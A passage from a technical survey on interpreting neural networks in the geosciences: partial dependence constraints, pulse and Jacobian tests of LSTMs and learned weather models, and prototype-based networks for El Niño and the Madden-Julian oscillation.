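*BRP-GABLE* (2026) presents a way to build predictive models from rules, including models of how long people survive, and uses ALE to examine them. These models are not neural networks, but the ALE calculation is the same. For each continuous input, the researchers divided the recorded values into 20 intervals with about 5% of the records in each, and averaged the changes in the model's prediction.

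The predictions are on the scale of a Cox model, a standard tool for survival data, so the vertical axis shows the logarithm of the relative hazard. The hazard is the rate at which the event, such as death, occurs. If the curve is 0.7 higher at one value than at another, the hazard is about twice as high, since $e^{0.7} \approx 2$. The choice of scale affects what counts as an interaction. If an input doubles everyone's hazard, the individual curves all rise by the same 0.7 on the logarithmic scale and are parallel, but on the hazard scale they are much steeper for people at high risk than for people at low risk. Readers comparing two published curves should therefore check the axis first.

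In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) recommend partial dependence and individual curves to clinical researchers who ask how changing one variable affects predicted risk across patients. They add that such explanations describe associations the model has learned, not causes.

### Training a network to follow a given curve

So far, the curve has come after training. Claes, Geurts and Huynh-Thu (2026), in *Steering Neural Network Training through Interpretable Constraints Based on Partial Dependence*, reverse the order. They decide what the partial dependence should look like and train the network to match it. If $h(v)$ is the desired curve, the network minimises

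$$(1 - \lambda)\,E + \lambda\, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \big(\text{PD}_j(v_m) - h(v_m)\big)^2,$$

where $E$ is the usual mean squared error of the predictions and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the constraint.

The user need not know $h$ exactly. For example, engineers may expect the strength of concrete to grow with the logarithm of its age, $h(v) = a \ln v + b$, without knowing $a$ or $b$. Training then alternates between adjusting the network to the current curve and adjusting $a$ and $b$ to the network's current partial dependence. The user also chooses the values $v_m$ at which to compare the curves. These values can be those in the training records or evenly spaced points, which may extend beyond the range of the records.

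In one simulated test, the outcome was the product of a function of $x_0$ and a function of $x_1$, and the inputs had a correlation of 0.5. Networks trained with the constraint on 50 records made errors about as large as those of ordinary networks trained on 300. They did much better still with evenly spaced points. In a second simulated problem, a constraint on two inputs with linear effects made little difference, because ordinary training learned those effects anyway.

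Claes and colleagues then used real measurements of 1,030 concrete samples, with age and seven ingredients as inputs. They trained on 100, 50 or 25 samples and repeated each test with 20 different selections. The logarithmic constraint reduced the errors most when there were few samples and gave no advantage with 100. It helped far more when they trained only on concrete up to 15 days old and tested on older samples. Ordinary networks did badly on this test, as did networks constrained only at the recorded ages. Networks constrained at evenly spaced ages over the whole range had errors close to those of networks trained on older samples too. A test on the acidity of inland waters, with a logarithmic response to alkalinity, gave a similar result.

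This is a sensible use of prior knowledge when data are scarce. It needs more computation, because each comparison with $h$ requires running the network on many altered records. Claes and colleagues suggest using a random sample of the records to reduce the computation.

But the resulting curve is no longer independent evidence for the relation. If a network was trained to have a logarithmic partial dependence, finding one only shows that the training worked. Claes and colleagues tested how well the method tolerates mistaken knowledge by replacing the logarithm with a square root, which they regard as the wrong law for concrete. When the training data covered all ages, the partial dependence followed a square root. The two laws differ considerably for old concrete. Strength increases as much between days 90 and 180 as between days 7 and 14 under the logarithm, but about 3.6 times as much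 under the square root.

Prediction errors on new samples can still provide evidence, because the constraint doesn't guarantee small errors. When the training data covered all ages, the logarithm improved on ordinary training when there were few samples, while the square root never did, which counts somewhat in favour of the logarithm. For concrete older than the training data, however, the two constraints gave nearly equal errors, and both did much better than no constraint. This supports the idea that strength keeps rising ever more slowly, but hardly distinguishes one such law from another. The ordinary networks offer better evidence, because with 100 samples of all ages their partial dependence followed a logarithmic trend without any constraint.

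Correlated inputs weaken the evidence further. For the same four runoff days, the partial dependence at $r = 0.2$ averages one prediction for a day that occurred and three for combinations that did not. A flexible network could predict all four days perfectly and still have almost any partial dependence at $r = 0.2$, because the records do not constrain the other three predictions. Claes and colleagues report that correlation did not harm their method in the simulated test, but in that test they already knew the correct form of the curve.

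The constraint also applies only to the average. Half the individual curves could rise twice as fast as intended while the other half stayed flat, and the partial dependence would still match $h$. Claes and colleagues suggest constraining individual curves in future work. Until then, users can plot the individual curves after training to see whether each record follows the imposed law or only the average does.

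## Response functions of hidden units and of models with memory

The runoff function $q(r, s)$ takes soil wetness as an input. Soil wetness is seldom measured across a whole river basin, so networks that predict river flow usually receive a long sequence of past weather instead. Such a network predicts different flows for the same rain after wet weeks and after dry ones, so no single curve of today's flow against today's rain can describe it.

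A *recurrent network* processes a sequence by keeping a list of numbers, its *hidden state*, and updating it at each step from the previous state and the new input. The smallest possible example has a state of one number:

$$h(t) = 0.8\,h(t-1) + x(t).$$

Let $h$ be the water in the soil, a fifth of which drains away each day, and let the runoff be $\max(0,\; h - 3)$. After a long dry spell $h$ is 0, so one unit of rain raises it to 1 and produces no runoff. After a long wet spell $h$ is 5, and one unit of rain that day keeps it there, so the runoff is 2. Without that rain, $h$ would fall to 4 and the runoff to 1. The same rain therefore adds one unit of runoff after a wet spell and none after a dry spell.

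### Pulses, sustained changes and Jacobians

In a *pulse test*, the user changes the input at one step, runs the network on the original and the changed sequence, and plots the difference at every later step. In a *sustained-change test*, the user changes the input at every step from some point onwards. For the state $h$, starting from 0, the two tests give:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
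|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit at step 1 only | 1 | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| One unit at every step | 1 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 2.95 | 3.36 | 4.46 | 4.94 |

The pulse shows how long the memory lasts, with about half its effect gone after three days. Under the sustained change, the state settles at 5, the only value that satisfies $h = 0.8h + 1$. Because this update is linear, the second row is the running total of the first. A nonlinear output's sustained response can't be found by adding up its pulse response, and its response isn't proportional to the size of the pulse. After a dry spell, a pulse of 1 produces no runoff, a pulse of 4 produces 1 on the first day, and a pulse of 8 produces 5.

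The *Jacobian* is a table of responses to very small changes. It has a row for each output and a column for each input, and its entries are

$$J_{ij} = \frac{\partial y_i}{\partial x_j},$$

the change in output $i$ per unit change in input $j$. For today's runoff, with the rain of today, yesterday and the day before as inputs, the row is (1, 0.8, 0.64) when $h$ is above 3 and (0, 0, 0) when it is below. Backpropagation gives the whole row at once, whereas a pulse test covers one input at a time. But a Jacobian, like an attribution map, describes only the state at which the user computed it.

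### Watching one unit as a text goes by

Users can plot a hidden unit in the same way as an output. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They printed passages with each character coloured by the value of one unit at that point.

Their units came from a *long short-term memory* network, or LSTM, which is also the usual choice in hydrology. An LSTM stores information in memory cells, and each cell follows the rule

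$$c(t) = f(t)\,c(t-1) + i(t)\,g(t).$$

The *forget gate* $f$ has the same role as the 0.8 in the soil example, but the network recomputes it at every step as a value between 0 and 1. The product $i\,g$ is the new content.

One cell's activation started high on each line and fell slowly with every character until the line ended. Other cells were active inside quotation marks or comments, or became more active as the code was indented further. One cell kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training had passed gradients back over only 100. Holding information that long takes a forget gate very close to 1. With a constant gate of 0.99, only a tenth of the cell's content would survive 230 steps unless the cell renewed it. Karpathy and colleagues found cells whose forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time.

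These cells are selected examples, and many others had no obvious meaning. The coloured text shows only that a cell is active inside quotations, and the cell might be responding to the vocabulary of dialogue rather than the quotation mark. A pulse test could distinguish these explanations by deleting the opening mark, keeping the words unchanged, and checking whether the cell still becomes active.

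### The average response to a word

With hundreds of units, nobody can read through coloured text for each one. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, summarise a unit by its *expected response* to each word. They find every place in a text where word $w$ occurs and average the change in unit $i$ at that step:

$$\hat{s}_i(w) = \frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t:\, w(t) = w} \big[h_i(t) - h_i(t-1)\big],$$

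where $n_w$ is the number of occurrences. (For an LSTM, they use the memory cell $c$ in place of $h$.) The words with the largest average responses, positive or negative, then serve as the description of the unit. Ming and colleagues chose this over activation maximisation because words are discrete, so a search can't move from one to another in small steps. In an LSTM with 600 cells per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar patterns of response across the cells, while "for" produced a very different one.

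They average the responses because the same word changes a unit by different amounts, depending on the previous state. But opposite responses can cancel in this average, as they can in partial dependence. For example, a cell might switch from 0 to 1 when a quotation opens and back to 0 when it closes, in a text that uses the same mark for both. Its response to the mark is +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the expected response is 0, and the mark would not appear in the cell's description even though the cell detects quotations perfectly. Ming and colleagues also plot the spread of the responses around the average, which would reveal a cell like this.

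The soil example has a different problem, because the expected response to rain includes drainage that would have happened anyway. On a day with one unit of rain, $h$ changes by $1 - 0.2\,h(t-1)$, which is +1 after a dry spell and 0 after a wet one. If nine out of ten rainy days fall in wet spells, the expected response is only 0.1, even though rain always leaves $h$ one unit higher than it would have been without rain. More data of the same kind would not correct this error. A pulse test avoids it by subtracting a run without the rain.

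### Rivers under imposed warming

Hydrologists have used sustained-change tests to check whether LSTMs can predict river flow in a warmer climate. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, studied 212 river basins around the Great Lakes. Their LSTM predicts a day's flow from the past 365 days of weather and 30 fixed properties of the basin, such as its soil. They compared it with three process-based models, in which hydrologists write the equations for storage and flow.

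On ordinary tests, the LSTM did much better than the process-based models. Wi and Steinschneider held back 71 basins from training and scored the predictions with the Kling–Gupta efficiency, which has a maximum of 1. The LSTM's median score was above 0.71, while the process-based models scored between 0.54 and 0.58 with settings taken from a nearby basin. They also cite earlier work that gave a reason to expect sensible behaviour inside such networks, in which the memory cells of LSTMs trained only on river flow correlated strongly with independent measures of soil moisture and snow.

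They then added 4 °C to every day's temperature and left the rain unchanged. Warming should reduce the flow because more water evaporates. To judge how much, they used *potential evapotranspiration*, the water that soil and plants would lose if the supply were unlimited, which is also one of the LSTM's inputs. One formula for it uses temperature and day length, and another also uses the energy from sunlight. The two agree closely in today's climate, but the first gives a much larger increase with warming, which is exaggerated according to earlier studies. A model that uses this input properly should therefore predict a smaller loss of flow with the energy-based formula.

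With the temperature-based formula, all the models predicted similar losses, with medians between 17% and 25%. With the energy-based formula, the process-based models predicted losses of 6% to 9%, but the LSTM still predicted 20%. A second LSTM, trained on 531 basins across the United States, predicted a loss of about 25%, so training on a wider range of climates did not reduce the predicted loss.

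Wi and Steinschneider traced the likely cause by comparing pairs of American basins with nearly equal rainfall. A basin 4 °C warmer than its pair had about 20% less flow on average, close to the loss the networks predicted. But the warmer basin also received about 9% more sunlight. Its potential evapotranspiration was about 20% higher, whereas the energy-based formula gives a rise of only about 11.5% for 4 °C of warming with the same sunlight. The networks apparently treated the whole difference between cool and warm places as an effect of temperature. Testing on the held-back basins could not reveal this mistake, because the warmer basins among them are also sunnier.

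Wi and Steinschneider built an LSTM that accounts for all the water and returns any loss above the potential evapotranspiration to the river. Its losses under warming were similar to those of the process-based models. Accounting for the water without this limit was not enough to achieve that. The new model predicted the held-back basins about as well as the ordinary LSTM did.

The test creates unrealistic inputs, since a day 4 °C warmer would probably also differ in humidity and sunlight. Wi and Steinschneider acknowledge that some loss of accuracy is expected when correlations between inputs change. The 20% is therefore evidence that the network has not separated two causes, rather than an estimate of its error in a full climate projection. The user also has to decide which inputs to change together. When Wi and Steinschneider adjusted the fixed basin properties that depend on climate, such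 as average temperature, the Great Lakes networks predicted *more* water in 15% to 40% of the basins, depending on the network and the formula.

For some quantities, nobody knows the right answer. For example, the process-based models disagreed on whether warming would raise or lower the flow on the driest days, and the LSTM's predictions fell between theirs. The test therefore gives no reason to doubt or trust the LSTM on this quantity.

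### When only the direction is known

Reichert, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models*, make this distinction part of the method. *Metamorphic testing* means changing an input in a way for which experts know at least the direction of the response. They increased all rainfall by 10%, or all temperatures by 1 °C, and calculated the difference in flow $Q$ on each day:

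$$\Delta Q_P = Q(1.1P,\; T) - Q(P,\; T), \qquad \Delta Q_T = Q(P,\; T + 1\,°\text{C}) - Q(P,\; T).$$

They trained an LSTM on 671 American basins and fitted two simpler hydrological models, GR4neige and HBV, to each basin separately. For the tests, they chose 12 basins where all three models fitted well, so that a poor fit could not explain an odd response. In later years not used for fitting, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency was between 0.67 and 0.91 (1 is a perfect fit, and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow).

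More rain raised the flow in every model. In the four warm, low-lying basins, which get little snow, warming should lower the flow, except briefly when a flood peak shifts in time. The two simpler models behaved this way, but the LSTM often predicted more flow, particularly during floods. In the very high basins, warming should bring more meltwater early and less later. All the models showed this pattern, but the LSTM's response was smaller and smoother.

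Reichert and colleagues classify such results by two questions, whether the direction is as expected and whether the models agree:

| | Models agree | Models disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Direction as expected | More rain in warm, low basins | Warming in very high basins: the right size is unknown |
| Direction not as expected | Would suggest a fault in all the models, or a mistaken expectation | Warming in warm, low basins: at least one model is wrong |

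The LSTM might still have been right about the low basins, because it had data from hundreds of basins in many climates and the two simpler models could share the experts' mistakes. So Reichert and colleagues retrained it on smaller and smaller sets of low-lying basins. When they used only basins with an average elevation below 300 metres, the response to warming became mostly negative, as expected. All these versions fitted the observed flows very well. Two networks that predict opposite changes for the same river can't both be right, so this is strong evidence of a fault, whether or not the experts' expectation is correct.

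The remedy is less clear. Adding mountain basins to the training data made the response of the low basins worse. But in an earlier test that Wi and Steinschneider describe, an LSTM trained on 15 Californian basins often predicted more runoff with warming, and a network trained on 531 basins across the country did so less often. Whether extra basins help seems to depend on how informative they are about the change in question, which is hard to know in advance.

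### Learned convection in climate models

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too wide to contain individual storm clouds, so modellers estimate their effects separately. A network can do this by taking the temperature and humidity at each height in a column of air and predicting how much the clouds heat and moisten each level. The network has no memory of its own, but its predictions change the air, and the changed air is part of its next input, so the combined model behaves like the state $h$. If the factor in that example were 1.1 instead of 0.8, a disturbance of 1 would grow to about 117 in 50 steps.

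Brenowitz, Beucler and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-Learning Parametrizations of Convection*, analysed networks that differed widely in stability. Two had the same architecture, nine layers of 256 units, but were trained on different versions of a simulation, and one was tuned less. The first ran inside a climate model for several years, while every run with the second crashed within about two weeks. A third network, trained on a more detailed simulation, crashed after six days.

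In one test, Brenowitz and colleagues computed a response surface over two properties known to control storms, the moisture of the lower atmosphere and its stability (its resistance to rising air). To avoid the unrealistic inputs of partial dependence, they sorted the training columns by moisture and stability, averaged all the inputs within each group and ran the network on the averages. The networks from both kinds of simulation predicted stronger heating and drying in moist, unstable air, in line with observations. Evidently, a network can have a sensible response surface and still produce an unstable simulation.

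They also computed Jacobians, which atmospheric scientists call linear response functions. For a network with temperature and humidity at 34 heights, the Jacobian is a 68-by-68 matrix. The surrounding air also moves in response to the heating, so the matrix alone can't predict a crash. Brenowitz and colleagues therefore combined it with simplified equations for gravity waves, waves of rising and sinking air, and calculated how fast each wave would travel and grow. Simulations became unstable when the network supported growing waves that travelled faster than 5 metres per second, while growing waves that stood still did no catastrophic harm. Modellers can make this calculation before they put a network into a climate model, though the threshold comes from only a few networks. Testing predictions on held-back columns of air would not reveal the instability, since each prediction covers a single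 time step.

A mistaken cause may also explain the crashes with the networks trained on the detailed simulation. Storms moisten the upper atmosphere, so humidity there is correlated with heavy rain, and a network can learn to predict rain as if the humidity caused it. In earlier work by Brenowitz and Bretherton, removing the upper levels from the inputs stopped the crashes. The other crashes don't seem to have this cause and remain partly unexplained.

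*Using machine learning to parameterize moist convection* (2018) examines a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The forest's output changes in steps, so its slope is zero almost everywhere and a Jacobian would be uninformative. The researchers therefore changed each input by a finite amount. They also checked that doubling the change roughly doubled the response, a simple test of whether a linear summary is adequate.

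### Disturbances in learned weather models

Some networks now forecast the weather of the whole globe, using each forecast as the input for the next. *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model* (2023) reports pulse tests on one of them, Pangu-Weather. In four standard experiments, the researchers added a local disturbance to the starting state and followed its development. They judged the network's responses physically realistic in all four. They had expected the disturbance to affect the whole globe at once, because nothing in the training prevents that. In the real atmosphere, a disturbance takes time to travel.

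A different disturbance gave a less favourable result for the same model. *Arnoldi Singular Vector perturbations for machine learning weather prediction* (2025) reports that Pangu-Weather strongly damps random noise in its first forecast step. The article suggests that the network filters out the noise by compressing the weather into a much smaller internal representation. It also cites an earlier finding that the model has no "butterfly effect", the rapid growth of tiny disturbances that limits how far ahead anyone can forecast. This response is known but wrong, which matters to researchers studying how forecasts diverge, although someone who needs only a single good forecast may never notice it.

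Random noise is also a poor way to find the disturbances that matter most, so meteorologists search for the one that grows fastest. This search is a form of activation maximisation in which the starting disturbance is the input and its later effect takes the place of the unit's activation. The result may likewise exploit a quirk of the network.

*Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) describes a check for FuXi, another learned weather model. The researchers find the disturbance of limited size that most affects the forecast. They compare its growth in FuXi with that of random noise, of the two combined, and of differences between forecasts started at different times. They then add the same disturbance to WRF, a weather model built on physical equations. If it grew only in FuXi, it would probably be an artefact, like the speckle that an image classifier labels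 as a bell pepper. Similar growth in both would be much better evidence that the real atmosphere is sensitive to it, provided that WRF is accurate for such storms.

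## Prototypes in weather and climate research

Climate scientists have also built prototypes for networks that only have to recognise a known pattern in the atmosphere or ocean. Decades of research describe these patterns, so scientists can compare the prototypes with those descriptions.

### El Niño in a map of the ocean

El Niño is a warming of the tropical Pacific that returns every few years and affects weather around the world. La Niña is its cool counterpart. Toms and colleagues, whose gradient ascent procedure was described earlier, trained a network to tell the two apart from a monthly map of sea-surface temperatures. They chose an easy task to see whether the method would recover what was already known.

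The maps covered the globe in cells one degree wide. Each cell held an *anomaly*, the difference from the 1980–2009 average at that place, with any linear trend removed. The network had two hidden layers of eight units each. Toms and colleagues trained it on 654 months from 1880 to 1990 and tested it on 168 months from 1990 to 2017. It was right for every month in both periods, while a method based on linear regression was right for 81.5% of the months.

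They then started from a map of zeros and searched for the map that made the network most confident of El Niño. In the tropical Pacific, the result closely resembled the average of 337 observed El Niño months in pattern and strength. Elsewhere, for example in the Atlantic, some anomalies differed from the observed average in size or sign. Layerwise relevance propagation, an attribution method, assigned these regions little importance, and climate scientists don't usually count them as part of El Niño.

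The observed average and the earlier literature are both good checks on whether the search works. They are less useful for learning what defines El Niño for the network, because Toms and colleagues labelled the months using the Niño3.4 index, the average sea-surface temperature anomaly in a single box in the Pacific (5°S to 5°N, 170°W to 120°W). Months with an index above 0.5 counted as El Niño and months below −0.5 as La Niña, and they left out the rest. The box contains about 500 of the 64,800 cells on the map. Everything the prototype shows outside it is there because it tends to accompany warmth in the box, or by accident.

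A penalty on large weights during training makes such spreading more likely. If a map has only two cells, one inside the box and one outside, and their anomalies were always equal in the training months, any two weights that add up to 1 reproduce the index perfectly. The penalty, which depends on the sum of the squared weights, is smallest when both weights are 0.5. The prototype therefore shows equal warming in both cells, although only the inside cell defines the label. Testing on other months may not reveal this. For example, if the inside cell is at 1 and the outside cell at −0.5, the network computes 0.25 and still correctly classifies the month as El Niño. Toms and colleagues used a strong penalty of this kind to prevent overfitting, and report that their conclusions held over a wide range of strengths.

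The labels are based on an average over a box, which is a linear function of the map, so a linear classifier with equal weights inside the box and zeros outside should be right almost every time. It might miss a few months, because the index came from a separate source and Toms and colleagues had removed trends from the maps. They conclude that nonlinearity is important for describing El Niño, since the network did better than regression. But their regression method weighted every cell by how strongly its temperature varied with the index, so unrelated warmth in other oceans could change the result. That method scored 81.5%, and a different linear method can do better.

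The prototype also merged two known types of El Niño, one centred in the eastern Pacific and one in the central Pacific. But the attribution maps separated them, highlighting different parts of the ocean for an eastern event in 1998 and a central one in 1987.

### Forecasting a season ahead

In a harder example, Toms and colleagues trained a network to predict from maps of the ocean north of 20°S whether the 60-day average temperature at a place near the west coast of North America would be warmer or colder than usual. The network was right 67% of the time when the 60 days were centred two months after the map. The test set contained about 7,000 days, but these cover only about 117 separate 60-day periods, so the accuracy is less certain than it would be with 7,000 independent samples.

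The prototype for a warm spell had strong anomalies in the tropical Pacific and the North Pacific, both of which earlier studies had identified as sources of predictability. Toms and colleagues also trained networks on maps from different times, ranging from 180 days before the land temperatures to 60 days after them. At the longest lead times, the prototypes and regression both emphasised the tropical Pacific. When the maps came from the same time as the land temperatures or from 60 days later, the North Pacific dominated the prototypes, while regression still emphasised the tropics.

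Since the networks were slightly more accurate than regression at every time gap, Toms and colleagues conclude that the North Pacific is the main influence on temperatures at the same time. Earlier research they cite gives some outside support, since it found a separate North Pacific influence. However, the prototypes can't show the direction of that influence. The North Pacific also dominated the map from 60 days after a warm spell, which is too late to show the cause. A pattern of winds that warmed both the land and the nearby ocean would produce the same prototypes.

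### The Madden-Julian oscillation

The Madden-Julian oscillation is a large area of tropical storms that forms over the western Indian Ocean and travels east into the Pacific over 30 to 60 days. Researchers divide the journey into eight phases. In *Testing the Reliability of Interpretable Neural Networks in Geoscience* (2019), Toms, Kashinath and colleagues trained networks to recognise the phase from daily maps of the tropics. The maps showed outgoing longwave radiation, which is low where high cloud traps heat, and wind, temperature, humidity and pressure-surface height at three levels of the atmosphere.

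The oscillation changes with the seasons, so the researchers trained a separate network for each week of the year, using data from 121 days around it. In years held back from training, the network for 10 January identified the correct phase 74% of the time and was within one phase 92% of the time. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. Linear regression was about half as accurate as the networks throughout the year.

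Toms and colleagues take this as evidence that the oscillation is nonlinear, but the labels again give reason for doubt. They came from an index with two values, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each essentially a weighted sum of filtered cloud data. The phase is the direction of the point $(p_1, p_2)$ from the origin. If phase $k$ is centred on the angle $\theta_k$, a linear classifier can give it the score

$$p_1 \cos\theta_k + p_2 \sin\theta_k,$$

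which is highest for the phase nearest to the point. The same kind of filtered cloud data was among the inputs. The weights in the index change somewhat with the date, but a linear classifier should still be able to come close to the right answer. The poor score of the regression therefore probably reflects the difficulty of finding good weights for tens of thousands of correlated inputs, rather than the physics of the storms.

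The cloud prototypes moved east from phase to phase in winter and north-east in summer, as cloud does in the index. This agreement shows that the networks had learned their labels and that the search could recover them. The wind prototypes are a more independent check, because the labels were based on cloud alone. In winter, the upper-level winds resembled a well-known theoretical response of the tropical atmosphere to heating by storms.

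Researchers conventionally place the extended winter season of the oscillation between October and March. Toms and colleagues compared each week's prototypes with those for 10 January and 1 August, the usual peaks of the winter and summer patterns, and assigned the week to the season with the higher correlation. For cloud, this put winter between mid-November and late April. They recommend moving the conventional seasons at least one month later.

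Some of this shift follows from the choice of the two reference dates. If the pattern changed at a steady pace from one date to the other and back, it would switch from winter to summer around 21 April and from summer to winter around 21 October. The reported spring boundary is where steady change would put it, so only the autumn boundary clearly adds information. Neighbouring networks also shared most of their training data, which makes the date of any sudden change less precise. All the evidence for the shift comes from these networks. Researchers could test it without them by directly correlating the observed storm patterns for each week, using data from other decades.

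### Starting from a real map to find faults in climate models

Barnes, Toms and colleagues (2020), in *Indicator patterns of forced change learned by an artificial neural network*, used the search to compare climate models with observations. They trained a network to identify the year from a map of that year's average temperatures, using simulations of 1920 to 2099 from 29 climate models. To do this, the network has to find changes that greenhouse gases and other outside influences cause in all the models, despite the natural variation from year to year.

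The output had one class for each decade, and a year between two class centres was split between them. For example, 1984 counted as 90% "1985" and 10% "1975", and the weighted average gives back 1984. The network had two hidden layers of 20 units. Although it was trained only on simulations, it put observed maps from 1956 to 2018 in roughly the right order. The correlation between predicted and actual years was above 0.9 in all 21 training runs.

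When Barnes and colleagues subtracted the global average from every map, so that only regional differences remained, the network dated observed maps about 30 years too late. For example, it predicted 2016 for the 1985 map. They then started gradient ascent from the 1985 map instead of from zeros, with 1985 as the target, and stopped after 189 small steps, once the prediction was correct and stayed correct. The final map looked almost the same as the original. The difference between the two showed cooling over the continents and the North Pacific and warming over the other oceans.

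They attributed this difference to the climate models being too cold over land compared with the oceans. Starting from the 2015 map gave a similar pattern. They did the same with rainfall, for which the network predicted the year 2000 from the 1985 map. The search added rain off the west coasts of South America and southern Africa and removed it from northern Africa and central Asia, so they concluded that the models are too wet in the first group of regions and too dry in the second. A search from the 2005 map gave much the same result.

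The interpretation goes further than the method allows, because the changes depend on the network's weights as well as on the faults. Suppose that the network looks only at the anomalies $a$ and $b$ of two land regions and predicts the year

$$1985 + 31\,(a + b).$$

Suppose that in the models both anomalies are 0 in 1985, while the observed values are $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. The network predicts 2016. Because the two slopes are equal, the search lowers both anomalies by 0.5 and ends at (0.5, −0.5). The difference map shows the same difference in both regions, though the models were wrong about only one of them. The map would be identical if the models had been wrong by the same amount about only the other region.

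A nonlinear network's slopes can vary from map to map, but similar changes from two starting years are still weak evidence of a real fault, because the same network produced both. One could check directly by subtracting the average simulated map for the years around 1985 from the observed one. The difference map can then show which known disagreements affect the network's answer.

Barnes and colleagues had better outside evidence for their attribution maps. The maps for around 2000 highlighted eastern China, where air pollution is known to have cooled the surface while most of the world warmed. Several other highlighted regions also stood out in standard maps that compare the simulated change with natural variation or with the disagreement between models.

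### Networks with a prototype layer

All the prototypes so far came from a search after training. In another approach, the network learns a set of prototypes during training and has to use them for every prediction. *ProtoPNet*, which *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced for pictures of birds and cars, is the model for most of these networks. It works in three stages:

1. An encoder, made of ordinary convolutional layers, turns the image into a coarse grid of vectors. The vector $z_{uv}$ summarises the region around row $u$ and column $v$.
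2. A prototype layer compares each of these vectors with a set of learned prototype vectors $p_k$ and keeps the best match for each prototype.
3. A final layer adds up the matches with learned weights $w_{ck}$ to give a score for each class $c$.

In symbols, the similarity to prototype $k$ and the class score are

$$s_k = \max_{u,v}\; \log\frac{\|z_{uv} - p_k\|^2 + 1}{\|z_{uv} - p_k\|^2 + \epsilon}, \qquad a_c = \sum_k w_{ck}\, s_k.$$

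The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If it is 0.0001, the similarity is 9.2 for an exact match but falls to 2.4 at a squared distance of 0.1, 0.7 at 1 and 0.1 at 9, so only close matches have much effect.

A vector $p_k$ means nothing to a person, so training ties it to a real image. The network first adjusts the encoder and the prototypes together, with extra terms that pull each prototype towards patches of its own class and away from patches of other classes. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest encoded patch from a training image of its class:

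$$p_k \leftarrow \arg\min_{z}\, \|z - p_k\|.$$

The last step adjusts the weights $w_{ck}$ with everything else fixed. Replacing the prototypes usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and repeating the cycle lets the network adapt. Afterwards, the user can look up the source of every prototype, such as a place on a particular day. No prototype can be an unrealistic input, which is a clear advantage over a search that starts from an input of zeros.

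ProtoPNet scores a match the same wherever it occurs in the image, but the phases of the Madden-Julian oscillation differ mainly in where the storms are. *This Looks Like That There* (Barnes et al., 2022) therefore multiplies each similarity by a learned weight $\omega_k(u,v)$ for its location before taking the maximum.

They trained this version on daily maps of cloud and of winds at two heights, from 89 years between 1900 and 2010, and tested it on 22 other years. The nine classes were the eight phases and an inactive state, and each had ten prototypes. The network was right 73% of the time, against 11% for guessing. Without the location weights it never exceeded 30%. An ordinary network with a similar encoder reached 58% in the same run, but in most repeat runs with other random settings the ordinary network did slightly better than the prototype network. These results suggest that prototypes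 reduce accuracy only slightly, but they don't show that prototypes improve it.

For 14 October 2008, for example, the network correctly chose phase 2, mainly because the day matched a prototype from 18 November 1914. Both days had heavy cloud over the western Indian Ocean, with easterly winds above and westerly winds below. From phase 2 onwards, the prototypes that won most often moved east, as the storms do. For phase 1, most prototypes lay over the middle of the Pacific instead of the western Indian Ocean, where the storms begin. Barnes and colleagues suggest that the network may use winds from a forming event or from the end of the previous one, but they leave this for further study. The prototypes alone don't show whether this mismatch is a clue to something new about the start of an event or just a regularity that helps with classification.

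### When the network's similarity differs from a scientist's

The network compares encoded vectors rather than the maps themselves. A scientist sees similar clouds and winds in the maps for 2008 and 1914, but the encoder may have discarded these features or kept others that the scientist does not notice. Suppose an encoder outputs only the temperature difference between the western and eastern halves of a map. A map with 28 °C in the west and 26 °C in the east and a map with 18 °C and 16 °C are both encoded as 2, so the network treats them as an exact match, even though the second ocean is 10 °C colder.

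Images that look the same to a person can also match different prototypes. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, demonstrated this gap between similarity in the encoded space and in the image. Narayanan and Bergen (2024), in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, report that Hoffmann and colleagues found that changes too small for a person to see could drastically alter which prototypes the network matched. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend training on altered images to make the matches more stable. Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because … Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, also raise the concern that the similarity a network learns can differ from the similarity people see.

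The box drawn around a prototype can also mislead. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) argue in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that when existing networks present a match with one part of an object, the match depends on the entire image. Each vector in a deep encoder can draw on a large area, so a box around the Indian Ocean on a weather map might hide an influence from the Pacific. A user can test for this by replacing everything outside the box with the weather of another day and checking whether the similarity changes.

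The best match does not explain the whole decision either. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) points out that fully justifying a decision may also require less active prototypes. For example, if the best match adds 2.2 points to one class and five weaker matches add 0.5 each to another, the second class wins by 2.5 to 2.2. A figure that shows only the strongest match would not show how close the decision was.

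### Separate prototypes for each variable

When a prototype covers cloud and wind together, a match could be due to any of them. Narayanan and Bergen (2026), in *Prototype-based Explainable Neural Networks with Channel-specific Reasoning for Geospatial Learning Tasks*, remove some of this ambiguity by learning separate prototypes for each variable. They compared their network with an ordinary one and with one whose prototypes combine all the variables:

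| Task | Ordinary network | Combined prototypes | Separate prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial images of digits | 93.7% | 68.5% | 97.8% |
| Phase of the Madden-Julian oscillation | 52.5% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| Land use in satellite images | 94.5% | 93.2% | 92.6% |

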